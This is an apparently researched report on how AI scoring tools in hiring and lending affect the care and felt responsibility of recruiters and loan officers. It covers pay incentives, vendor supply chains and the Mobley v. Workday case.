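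Someone who asks for guidance on overrides may want to catch the AI's mistakes, or may want a rule to point to if an override goes wrong. The thirteen people who volunteered, out of 1,411, may be unusually interested in the subject.

### Telling people that they are responsible

In a 2023 experiment, Kupfer and colleagues tested whether reminding people that a decision is their responsibility makes them check more carefully. The reminder did not increase checking, but a warning about errors did. The 93 participants were mostly psychology students, with an average age of 23, and only ten had any HR experience, so the experiment is weak evidence about recruiters.

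Participants used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The researchers had planted three mistakes in each list. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it didn't recognize an academic title. The opening screen showed only ratings and a few keywords, so participants could find the mistakes only by opening the applicants' details. Software recorded how long they spent on each level of the dashboard, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened.

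Everyone received basic instructions. Some participants also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. Others read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| | Basic instructions only | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
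|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on applicants' chatbot interviews, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Said they checked because they felt responsible (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The warning increased checking on some measures but not others. People who read it didn't choose significantly better applicants, though they rated their decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions did. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the reminder on checking.

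The reminder raised participants' ratings of responsibility, but the question was a poor measure of it. Participants rated whether they had checked the dashboard because data protection law made them feel responsible, so their answers mix a feeling with a claim about behavior. Also, only the reminder group had read about that law. If we take the answers at face value, people in that group were more willing to say that responsibility had made them check, but the software recorded little extra checking. Some of the recruiters who told Surati and colleagues that they were in control showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

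The warning may have worked better because it gave people something to look for. Kupfer and colleagues offer two other explanations. Earlier research suggests that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide rather than for the result. People in experiments also expect the researchers to judge them, so even those given basic instructions may have already felt responsible.

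Whether people see the ranking before or after they read about the candidates may matter too. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which some participants saw an automated ranking first. These participants were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own abilities than those who read about the candidates first. Tom's system ranks the payroll applicants before he opens a single application. Reading the applications before seeing the ranking might strengthen his sense of ownership more than a reminder, though it would also take him more time.

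### More accurate AI and less attention

People may also check less because the AI is good enough that checking isn't worth the effort. Dell'Acqua describes this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper still unpublished in December 2024.

A correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter. If she examines an application properly, she always makes the right decision, but the effort reduces her payoff by C. If she relies on the AI instead, she is right with probability P. She therefore examines the application when 1 − C is greater than P.

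Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, a wrong one is worth 0, and the effort of examining an application subtracts C, which is 0.2. If the AI's advice leaves her 75% sure, examining the application is worth 0.8 and relying on the AI is worth 0.75, so she examines it and decides correctly. If a better AI leaves her 85% sure, she relies on it and gets 15% of such decisions wrong, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. In the full model, the strength of the AI's advice varies between applicants, so she examines some applications and not others. The effect is weaker if careful reading doesn't guarantee the right answer, as in real hiring.

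A recruiter who feels more responsible would presumably value a correct decision more, which has the same effect as lowering C. But two equally conscientious recruiters would still behave differently if one had a better AI, so a drop in checking doesn't necessarily mean that anyone feels less responsible.

Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 freelance recruiters. The job advertisement said they would be screening applicants for a large organization, so they had reason to think the candidates were real, unlike the students. They reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and judged only mathematical ability. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's math, so each decision had a correct answer. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI whose accuracy was given in the instructions. The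 first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and only the last 32 counted.

| AI's stated accuracy | Decisions that matched its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than everyone else, a large difference that fits the model. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference between the groups with the 75% and 85% versions could easily be chance. The 75% group did better only on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, and even that result was borderline.

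Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the researcher's descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. For example, one said the company was "very pleased" with the candidates selected and the other said only "pleased", so the wording may have affected how much care recruiters took. Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% AI did far worse than the AI would have done alone, and would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

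Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate rejected its advice about 26 times in 100, so "asleep" is an odd description of them. Their own accuracy was 74%, which implies that roughly 18 of those 26 rejections were of correct advice and only 8 were of mistakes. Even people who knew that their AI was almost never wrong went against it 15% of the time, at a cost to their own bonus. Experienced recruiters were more likely to reject the AI's advice, which helped them when the AI was weak but hurt them when it was strong.

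Company records suggest that real managers make the same mistake. In the 2015 working paper *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced job tests for low-skilled service work. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, though they may well have felt that those decisions were their own.

### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

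Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), found much heavier reliance on AI among 528 Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific. The participants were members of the public, and each received $8.65 regardless of how well they chose.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three men to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had two men from one racial group and one from the other. Participants saw no AI recommendations in the first round. In the next three, they saw made-up ones that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided.

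Participants favored neither white nor non-white candidates when they had no AI advice or when the advice was balanced. When the AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, 90% of shortlists had a white majority, and when it recommended only the non-white candidates, 91% had a non-white majority. When the AI was moderately biased, the shortlists leaned toward the favored group about as often as its recommendations did.

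Norton (2026) wrongly describes the study's participants as recruiters in the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The 90% figure is also easy to misread, since half the shortlists would have leaned toward the favored group even if participants had ignored the AI. Still, participants with more hiring experience didn't seem to resist the bias any better than those with less.

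Lead author Kyra Wilson, quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), said that "unless bias is obvious" people were willing to accept it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article about the experiment, concludes that people can't adequately identify the biases they absorb from AI. But participants had little chance to do so in this experiment, because each saw completely one-sided advice in only one round, and an AI that recommends two men of the same race once isn't obviously biased. A real recruiter who used the same tool for a year would have more evidence to judge it by.

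More troublingly, the advice influenced even participants who later rated it as poor. When the AI had recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favor white candidates than they had been without AI. A recruiter could likewise sincerely tell an interviewer that she thinks little of the software, while her shortlists closely resemble its recommendations.

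### Why some participants relied on the advice and others didn't

The professionals in Italy and Germany picked the AI's preferred applicant 55% of the time, Dell'Acqua's recruiters agreed with the AI that was 85% accurate 74% of the time, and 90% of the shortlists in Wilson and colleagues' experiment leaned in the direction of the AI's advice. These percentages have different baselines. In the European and American experiments, 50% would mean that the advice had no effect. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have agreed with the AI more than half the time without seeing its advice, because both were usually right. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time would agree with an 85% accurate AI on about 65% of applications by coincidence (0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.15), if their mistakes were unrelated. So the advice may have raised agreement by only about 9 percentage points.

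For the 75% AI, the same calculation gives 61%, but the recruiters agreed with it only 53% of the time. Perhaps some of them were so suspicious of it that they tended to choose the opposite of what it recommended.

Only the American participants relied heavily on the AI, and they had the least reason to disagree with it. All four serious candidates were equally good, so following the recommendation would have seemed to each participant a harmless way to break a tie. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in age, income and education. The researchers had also just asked the professionals for their preferences and shown them a table of their answers, which probably encouraged them to stick to those preferences.

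Pay and time may have mattered too. Wilson and colleagues' participants had less than a minute per résumé and earned nothing extra for a good choice. The European participants compared six facts about each applicant and had money at stake. But unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, they didn't get practice rounds with feedback, so they had little chance to discover that the AI was better than they were.

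No one gave professionals and the public the same task, so these experiments don't show that professionals are more likely to act on their own judgment. A fair comparison would give recruiters the résumés Wilson and colleagues used, make one candidate clearly better than the rest, and have the AI recommend someone else.

### Losing credit for a standardized decision

Professionals may also go against advice to show others that they are needed. The psychologist Paul Meehl suggested in 1986 that experts resist standardized methods because using them makes the experts look less valuable. In *Threat of Technological Unemployment*, Nolan, Carter and Dalal (2016) tested his idea on two hiring methods that did not involve AI: structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions, and formulas for combining the results.

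NeoAcademic's *Hiring Managers Fear Being Replaced by Technology* (2016), a blog post, describes the two experiments in detail. In one, 468 workers from an online panel read about an HR manager who had just hired someone. They thought the manager had less control over the decision if the interview was structured, and also if a formula combined the results. Together, the two features explained 27% of the variation in their ratings, a lot for a short written description. Whether the new employee had turned out well or badly made little difference.

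The other experiment asked 150 people with hiring experience how colleagues would see them if they used these methods. Participants expected to lose credit, and those who worried about looking less valuable were less willing to use the methods.

In *Threat of Technological Unemployment, Use Intentions, and the Promotion of Structured Interviews*, Nolan, Dalal and Carter (2020) asked 360 people with hiring experience to compare structured and unstructured interviews. Participants rated how much others would see them as controlling the decision on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 4.17 for an unstructured interview and 2.85 for a structured one. Despite this difference in perceived control, 60% of those who read how much predictive ability they would lose with an unstructured interview preferred the structured one, compared with 36% of those who had no information about how well each kind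 worked.

All these participants were imagining a decision. A structured interview also still needs someone to conduct it, so recruiters might expect to lose more credit to an AI that both interviews and scores candidates, though these experiments can't show that.

The 2020 paper also cites research in medicine and accounting in which professionals who used standardized aids received less blame and less credit for their predictions. The experienced CleverLoan consultants seem to have missed the credit, while the newcomers seem to have been glad to avoid the blame. A recruiter has good reason to stress her own judgment when she talks about a successful hire, and to mention the software when a rejected applicant complains.

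### Agreement with the AI and felt responsibility

A recruiter could accept all five of an AI's recommendations without reading a single application, and still feel responsible when one of the five candidates turns out to have faked her references.

Overriding the algorithm wouldn't show that a recruiter felt responsible for the decision, since he might replace one of the five candidates only because his manager has started to question the need for a recruiter. The professionals in the European experiment constantly went against the AI, but the volunteers among them described themselves as representing their employers.

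Dell'Acqua asked recruiters whether they had "felt personally responsible for candidates' callback decisions", but didn't publish the answers. The answers would help to explain why recruiters with the weaker AI took longer over each application. If those recruiters felt more responsible than the others, the less reliable tool may have strengthened their sense of ownership. Otherwise, they probably just distrusted it.

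A better experiment would test whether recruiters who feel responsible for their decisions will spend extra time reviewing them. Some recruiters would work with AI and some without it. After the last decision, the researchers could tell each recruiter that one rejected applicant had asked for a second look, which would take five minutes and wouldn't affect the recruiter's pay. If AI weakens recruiters' sense of responsibility, fewer of those who used it should agree to reopen the file, regardless of how often they had followed its advice.

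## How volume targets, pay and monitoring affect the care staff take

Staff who spend an extra five minutes on a file usually lose time for other work. A loan officer on commission could be closing another loan, and a recruiter with vacancies to fill falls further behind. Both can stop checking once the score comes back because, if anyone asks later, they can say the applicant passed or failed.

### When another check doesn't pay

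Suppose Helen, the loan officer who had to refuse Luis's car loan, moves to a bank that pays her $20 for each loan she approves (the numbers are invented). She needs 40 minutes to complete a file with a passing score. If she spent another 20 minutes on each file calling the employer and reading bank statements, she could identify and refuse the 5% of these applicants who would default. The bank earns $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on one that defaults.

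| In an eight-hour day | Helen stops at the score | Helen checks further |
|---|---|---|
| Files completed | 12 | 8 |
| Loans approved | 12 | 7.6 |
| Loans that default | 0.6 | 0 |
| Helen's commission | $240 | $152 |
| Bank's profit before paying her | $420 | $2,280 |

Checking further is worth $1,860 a day to the bank but costs Helen $88. Taking back her commission on loans that default would hardly change her incentive, because she would lose only $12 a day by not checking. The bank would have to charge her about $147 for each default, more than seven times her commission, before she gained financially from checking.

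The calculation assumes another file is always waiting. If only eight people apply each day, Helen has time to check them all, and she loses just the $8 or so she would have earned on the people she refuses.

Commission can make refusals careless too. Suppose this bank allows exceptions for applicants like Luis, who scored just below the cutoff, but each request takes two hours and half fail. A request earns Helen $10 on average, while three ordinary files would take the same time and earn her $60. Changing the inputs and rerunning the score, as officers at the European bank did, takes a minute or two. Helen might feel responsible for Luis and still move on to the next file.

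### A bank that paid for volume

Researchers have measured how pay affects loan officers' effort, approvals and defaults, but these studies didn't measure whether pay changed how responsible the officers felt.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied one of the largest US commercial banks, which tried paying loan officers for volume. They had records of more than 30,000 small-business loan applications handled by over 130 officers in New England in 2004 and 2005. All the officers had been on fixed salaries. In January 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half of them by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar amount they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of their decisions. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers found fault with the underwriting of more than 5% of their approvals.

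The bank chose these officers for convenience rather than at random, taking those whose personnel records were on one of two computer systems left over from a merger. But the two groups had received similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004, so the comparison is fairly good.

The officers responded to the bonus by lending more to people who were already applying, and it didn't bring in the new customers management had hoped for. The number of loans rose by 31% and the average loan size by 15%. About 17% of borrowers in the bonus group got more than they had asked for, compared with 3.5% in the other group. Decisions, which normally took around 40 days, came about three days sooner.

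Defaults also rose. In the comparison group, 4.3% of loans made in 2005 were at least 90 days overdue within a year. The rate was 1.2 percentage points higher with the bonus, an increase of 28% (the paper's abstract gives 24%). In early 2006 the bank's risk managers recommended ending the scheme, and everyone went back to a fixed salary.

The approved applicants in the two groups looked equally creditworthy in the records, so Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers on the bonus overlooked bad signs the records didn't capture. The officers' own ratings support this. Before each decision, the loan officer interviewed the applicant in depth and summed up her opinion in a risk rating from 1 to 10. A worse rating made approval less likely among officers on a salary but had no measurable effect among those on the bonus, for whom outside credit scores counted nearly twice as much as before.

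An officer who approves a loan regardless of her written opinion has at least stopped acting on her judgment. The data can't show whether she noticed a problem and ignored it or didn't look hard enough to find one. The ratings given by officers on the bonus also stopped predicting default, which would make sense if those officers had been learning less about their applicants. But the number of days to a decision is a poor measure of effort, since a file can spend most of that time waiting for a document.

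Branch managers sat on the committees that approved these loans. They evidently went along with the officers, even though their own pay didn't depend on the officers' bonuses and their careers depended on making good credit decisions.

The officers gave outside scores more weight just as those scores were becoming less useful. In the bonus group, credit scores no longer predicted which borrowers would default. A model based on the previous year's loans also failed to predict defaults, mainly on loans larger than the applicant had requested. Few of the previous year's loans were like these, so an officer could cite a good score without having good reason to expect repayment.

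A bank may choose volume pay knowing that it has this effect. In a theoretical model by Heider and Inderst (2012), when stronger competition makes finding new borrowers more important, a bank may prefer to ignore soft information and turn its loan officers into salespeople. The New England bank introduced its bonus because competitors were paying this way. Helen's employer determines how much she loses by making the extra phone call, though the decision to call is hers.

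### Three ways to pay Indian loan officers

In a bank's records, it's hard to tell careless checking from a deliberate decision to take more risk. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, Journal of Finance, 2015) measured checking directly. The researchers had about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, evaluate old small-business loan applications, most with known outcomes. Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the original lender had declined. The officers didn't know these proportions.

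The researchers randomly varied the officers' pay, in rupees per application. The last column, calculated from these amounts, shows when an officer who cared only about the money would approve a loan.

| Pay scheme | Approved and repaid | Approved and defaulted | Declined | Approve if the chance of repayment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | Over 50% |
| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | Over 67% |
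| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | Anything |

Effort was measured by the number of file sections an officer opened. In some sessions, officers paid 3 rupees for each additional section. They opened about four sections on average in those sessions, and the scheme with a penalty raised this by roughly one. Officers under that scheme also approved fewer of the loans that had defaulted.

Officers on the volume bonus had no financial reason to open any section of an application or to refuse one. They approved about 79% of applications, compared with 71% under the baseline scheme, and approved more of the bad ones. But they still refused around a fifth, giving up 20 rupees each time, and they didn't open significantly fewer sections. The article's conclusion associates volume pay with low effort, but its estimates are too imprecise to establish that.

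Cole and colleagues suggest that the officers cared about their reputations. They may also have been reluctant to approve a loan they thought was bad, even though no bank would lose money in the experiment. Or they may have behaved well because researchers were watching.

Officers on the volume bonus also rated the same applicants as safer. These ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers had told them that session staff would never review the ratings. The article gives the largest difference as 0.3 standard deviations in one place and 0.16 in another. Perhaps officers looked less closely for problems, wanted their ratings to match their approvals, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. Officers who persuaded themselves could sincerely say that they used their best judgment.

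Paying for good outcomes is difficult because defaults take time to appear. When the researchers delayed payment by three months, the scheme with a penalty no longer increased the number of sections that officers bought. A real lender would often have to wait longer.

Individual differences mattered more than pay. Officers at the 75th percentile of effort opened about 45% more sections than those at the 25th, while switching from the baseline to the penalty scheme raised effort by 23%. Officers who said they wanted to live up to personal and professional expectations checked more under every scheme. This is the experiment's closest measure of felt responsibility, but it captures a general attitude, not a feeling about any particular applicant.

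### The end of the month

Many US mortgage officers have to meet a monthly quota. One sample contract requires at least three loans or $600,000 of lending a month. Officers who are behind near the end of the month have a strong reason to complete whatever loans they can.

Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions*, used daily records from a US commercial bank that set its mortgage officers a minimum monthly quota. The officers produced far more loans toward the end of the month, partly by processing applications faster and partly by approving marginal ones. Loans made on the last working day were more likely to become delinquent. The study measured output and loan quality, and its results are consistent with the idea that quotas make people careless.

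However, quotas can make officers work harder for an applicant. *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) examined US mortgage applications from 2018 to 2022. Applications arrived steadily, but about half of the loans closed in the last week of the month. In the first week, lenders were 2.4 percentage points less likely to approve Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances and the same software recommendation. By the last week, this gap had disappeared.

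The gap narrowed more among officers who had lent less than most of their colleagues the month before, and at lenders where poor performers tended to leave. Giacoletti and colleagues think these officers were under pressure to close loans and so put more work into difficult files. In a national survey, Black borrowers more often reported having to refile paperwork, get a property valuation revised or correct an error in their credit record, all of which a loan officer can help with.

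If this is right, some applicants refused early in the month could have been given a loan after another afternoon's work on their files. The lender's records would show the refusals, but not that this work was left undone.

Borrowers also have a reason to close late, because it reduces the interest they must pay in advance. Black borrowers didn't respond to this saving more than others did, and the researchers estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the change in the gap, probably about a quarter. But the researchers couldn't see officers' contracts or measure their effort, so the evidence for the quota explanation is indirect. The data also show when a loan closed but not when the lender approved it.

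In older data, loans that closed in the last week performed relatively better for Black borrowers. This is compatible with the delinquencies Tzioumis and Gee found, because they compared loans made on different days, not borrowers of different races. An officer rushing to meet a quota could approve some weak applicants and also some good ones who might otherwise have been rejected for messy paperwork.

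When pay also depends on repayment, officers seem to look after existing loans as well. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examines a large international bank that rewarded volume but penalized poor loan performance. When officers risked losing their bonuses, they looked for more new business and monitored their borrowers more, especially toward the end of the month.

### Scores as a check on staff

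A manager who reads that a colleague approved a $1,500 loan can't easily tell whether the decision was sensible. If the file also contains a score, she can compare the decision with it. Staff who expect this comparison might think harder about each decision, or they might follow the score to avoid questions.

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. A loan officer visits the applicant and collects information, for example by counting the tables served at a restaurant over lunch. A committee of that officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then decides whether to lend and how much. If the committee can't decide, it sends the application to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information.

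The bank had developed a score that used only information already in the file. In a four-month trial at eight branches, beginning in November 2010, the researchers randomly divided 1,421 applications into three groups. Committees decided the first group without a score and the second with one. For the third, they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the score, knowing that it would appear immediately afterward.

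Without a score, committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application and failed to decide 11% of the time. With scores, they spent about 46 seconds longer, mainly on applications that already took more time, and failed to decide roughly 40% less often. They also sent about half as many cases to the regional manager. Passing a case up is an easy way to avoid owning the decision, so committees were taking responsibility for more of the hard cases, at least in the sense of deciding them themselves.

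About three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before committees saw the score, so the information in it can't explain that part of the increase. Knowing that the score was coming seems to have been enough to make them decide. After seeing the score, they almost never changed a provisional decision.

Perhaps committee members didn't want to look careless in front of the branch manager if the score contradicted them. They may also have felt more confident because they expected the score to back them up. Paravisini and Schoar can't tell which, and they note that a score gives staff something to cite if a loan goes bad. By the third month, committees were deciding as many applications without scores as with them, possibly because they had learned to guess the score. This makes it harder to say how long the effect of being compared with a score would last.

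The applications in the experiment showed no clear difference in defaults. In a comparison of the eight branches with eight similar ones, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower where committees had scores, but the result was only marginally significant. The extra decisions don't appear to have been worse.

BancaMia's committees received the score as advice, with no binding cutoff, and their bonuses depended on repayment as well as on the number and size of loans. The New England officers' bonus had no direct link to repayment, and the officers had to justify any departure from the bank's usual practices. If staff have to explain themselves only when they disagree with a score or a guideline, agreeing is the safest choice. When they make a provisional decision before seeing the score, they have nothing to agree with yet. Asking for one added little or no time at BancaMia.

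The trial also provides little evidence about rejections. Loan officers had already discouraged most unsuitable applicants, and committees without a score rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided. The committees' work was mostly adjusting loan sizes.

### Recruiters' targets

Time to fill is the number of days between opening a vacancy and a candidate accepting the job. An employer might expect a recruiter to average 40 days, or to fill a certain number of vacancies each quarter. Recruitment agencies often earn a fee only if the employer hires their candidate, which works much like Helen's commission.

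These targets give recruiters little reason to look again at people they have rejected. Suppose Tom has five good candidates for the payroll job on day 20. If he looks through the rejected applications, finds Amira's on day 22 and interviews her, the offer moves from day 30 to day 36. That makes his average worse, even if she turns out to be the best person for the job and the company benefits for years. If he never looks, he meets his target and nobody learns about her.

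The same target could lead him to open the folder if the vacancy had been open for 70 days and nobody suitable had applied. HR staff at MultiCo did something similar when they lowered the algorithm's threshold for programs that were short of applicants. This is probably the best evidence on how the need to fill jobs affects screening, but it comes from one company, and a team with places to fill isn't quite the same as a recruiter with a personal target.

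Most of the other evidence, from interviews and vendors' figures, is about workload. It is consistent with targets making recruiters less careful, but recruiters with too many applications might read just as few of them if they had no target.

The evidence on lending is much stronger than the evidence on recruiting. Researchers compared loan officers on different kinds of pay, counted their approvals and tracked which borrowers repaid. The interview studies of recruiters didn't compare people on different targets. Dell'Acqua offered all recruiters the same bonus for accuracy, so his experiment can't show what happens when an employer rewards speed. Based on what loan officers do, it's reasonable to guess that time-to-fill targets reduce recruiters' care, but none of these studies tested this.

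Employers would also find the damage harder to notice. The New England bank saw within about a year that its bonus was producing bad loans, and it ended the scheme, but if Tom and his colleagues stopped reading too soon, their employer would still see vacancies filled on time.

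## How employers and vendors divide responsibility for hiring tools

An employer that notices its screening tool passing over good applicants might struggle to find out why, because several companies usually contribute to such a tool and each knows only part of how it works.

### One low rating and five parties

Suppose Rosa applies for Tom's next payroll vacancy (she and the numbers are invented). She has 15 years of payroll experience, but her résumé calls it "wages administration". The applicant tracking system (ATS) rates her match with the job as "low", and Tom's employer has set the system to show him only candidates rated "fair" or better.

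Rosa scored 56, and "fair" starts at 60. The software that extracts information from résumés missed a certificate listed in a sidebar, which lowered her score by 5 points. The language model used for scoring treated "wages" and "payroll" as less similar than they are, which lowered it by another 5. Each supplier can truthfully say that Rosa would have passed if the other's product had worked properly, and both can point out that the employer chose to hide everyone rated "low".

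| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the language model handles text in general | The model |
| Screening vendor | The scores and how they are calculated | The scoring, and the line between "low" and "fair" |
| ATS platform | Applications to all its customers | What appears on the recruiter's screen, and what data it shares |
| Employer | Its own applicants and hires | The job description, the filter and the choice of vendor |
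| Recruiter | The people on his list and a one-word rating | How far he looks beyond the list |

One company often fills several of these roles. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review research and regulations on these arrangements and describe three problems that Rosa's case illustrates. Components that look unbiased separately can discriminate when combined. Once someone detects discrimination, no party can tell which component caused it, because each sees only its own part. The employer usually has the legal duty to fix the problem but can't change the vendor's model, and the vendor can't change the employer's settings.

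Vendors also update and retrain their tools, which can change how a tool works without the employer doing anything. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, contracts rarely require an updated tool to be as fair as the previous version. A recruiter who learned over several months which ratings to distrust might have to learn this again after an update.

### Bias as something to fix later

Research on the people who build and sell these tools is scarce. Yarrow (2026), in *New Accelerants of Inequality Regimes*, interviewed 21 developers and hiring-platform vendors and found apathy about gender equality. The interviewees treated bias as something to fix once the product was in use, rather than address in its design.

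Bias can be fixed later only if somebody finds it. The employer may be best placed to notice who is missing from its shortlists, but it may assume that the vendor has already checked for bias. Yarrow's study was about gender equality, so it doesn't establish whom the developers would blame for a particular rejection.

Elisabeth Kelan interviewed 41 people, including HR professionals, technology experts and staff of AI companies, according to Compare the Cloud's *Employers are treating AI hiring bias as a risk to manage*. Many thought AI could reduce human bias, for instance through better training data and audits, but became more hesitant when discussing the limits of those remedies. Sharma and Molamohammadi write that vendors tend to present themselves as suppliers of neutral technology and attribute problems to how the employer used it.

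### The same applicants, rejected by many employers

Some problems are invisible to any single employer. Bommasani and colleagues' study of 4 million applications used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. Employers influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

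The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, about 58% of applicants on average. Employers typically rejected the others. The company also stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, about 3% (0.42⁴) would have received none. For ten positions, the same calculation gives about 0.02%, compared with the 4% observed. This assumes that every position was equally selective. The researchers also found more repeated rejections than chance would produce when they used each position's actual rejection rate.

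Sharing a vendor may not explain the whole gap. Some applicants may have been weaker, and employers using separate tools might also have rejected them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues tried to rule this out using an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicts. But the researchers had made the résumés equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on who was weak. The reused game results and 42 models that served more than one company are more direct evidence of the vendor's influence.

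*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm need not shut anyone out. If all employers rank people the same way, the first one hires from the top of the list and the next hires from further down. As many people end up without a job as when employers use different algorithms, though probably not the same people. The paper accepts that this argument fails if every employer applies a fixed threshold, and pymetrics used one to decide whom to recommend.

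However, nobody seems to have been rejected by every model. When pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, even the least successful person received 52 recommendations. But in a simulation where people applied to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Overall figures for the vendor pymetrics hid racial disparities in some positions. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning sign. When the researchers checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. An employer with good data on race could have found such a disparity in its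 own hiring, but would have missed it by relying on the vendor's average.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party could see enough to audit a whole hiring system, even if everyone cooperated. The pymetrics study suggests that cooperation still helps a good deal, since the vendor gave outsiders its data and reran its models for them. But the data covered only the recommendations, and the researchers would have needed records from all 156 employers to find out what recruiters did with those recommendations.

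### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known court case about this division is against a vendor, the software company Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and that all of them had rejected him, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

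Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Workday had not been the employer for any of those jobs, so he first argued that it was an employment agency, which US discrimination law also covers. In January 2024 the court dismissed the complaint but let him revise it, and he added the theories that Workday was an indirect employer or the employers' agent, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. An agent here is someone to whom an employer has delegated part of its job, such as rejecting applicants.

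The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC argued that software which rejects or advances candidates before the employer sees them does the work of an employment agency.

On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the employment agency theory because the complaint didn't support the claim that Workday recruited candidates for employers. But she let the agent theory go ahead, reasoning that if Mobley's allegations were true, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

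That distinction would probably separate Amira's rejection from Rosa's. Tom's employer chose both the knockout question and the answer that removed Amira, so the software only carried out an instruction. In Rosa's case, nobody at the company decided that "wages" was a poor match for "payroll". But many products do both kinds of sorting, and a recruiter looking at the results may not know which kind removed a given applicant.

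#### The May 2025 certification

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people in a similar position can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform on or after September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations".

Workday objected that nobody belonged in this group because it didn't recommend applicants or screen them out. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) compares this claim with the company's own product descriptions. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares a job posting with an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" on its website. Judge Lin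 wrote that even if the AI couldn't reject anyone by itself, taking part in a decision is broader than automatic rejection.

Workday also distanced itself from AI that other companies supply on its platform. Mobley alleges in his complaint that Workday's tools include pymetrics assessments. At the hearing, Workday described the feature in question as a bridge to third-party AI but offered no evidence for this.

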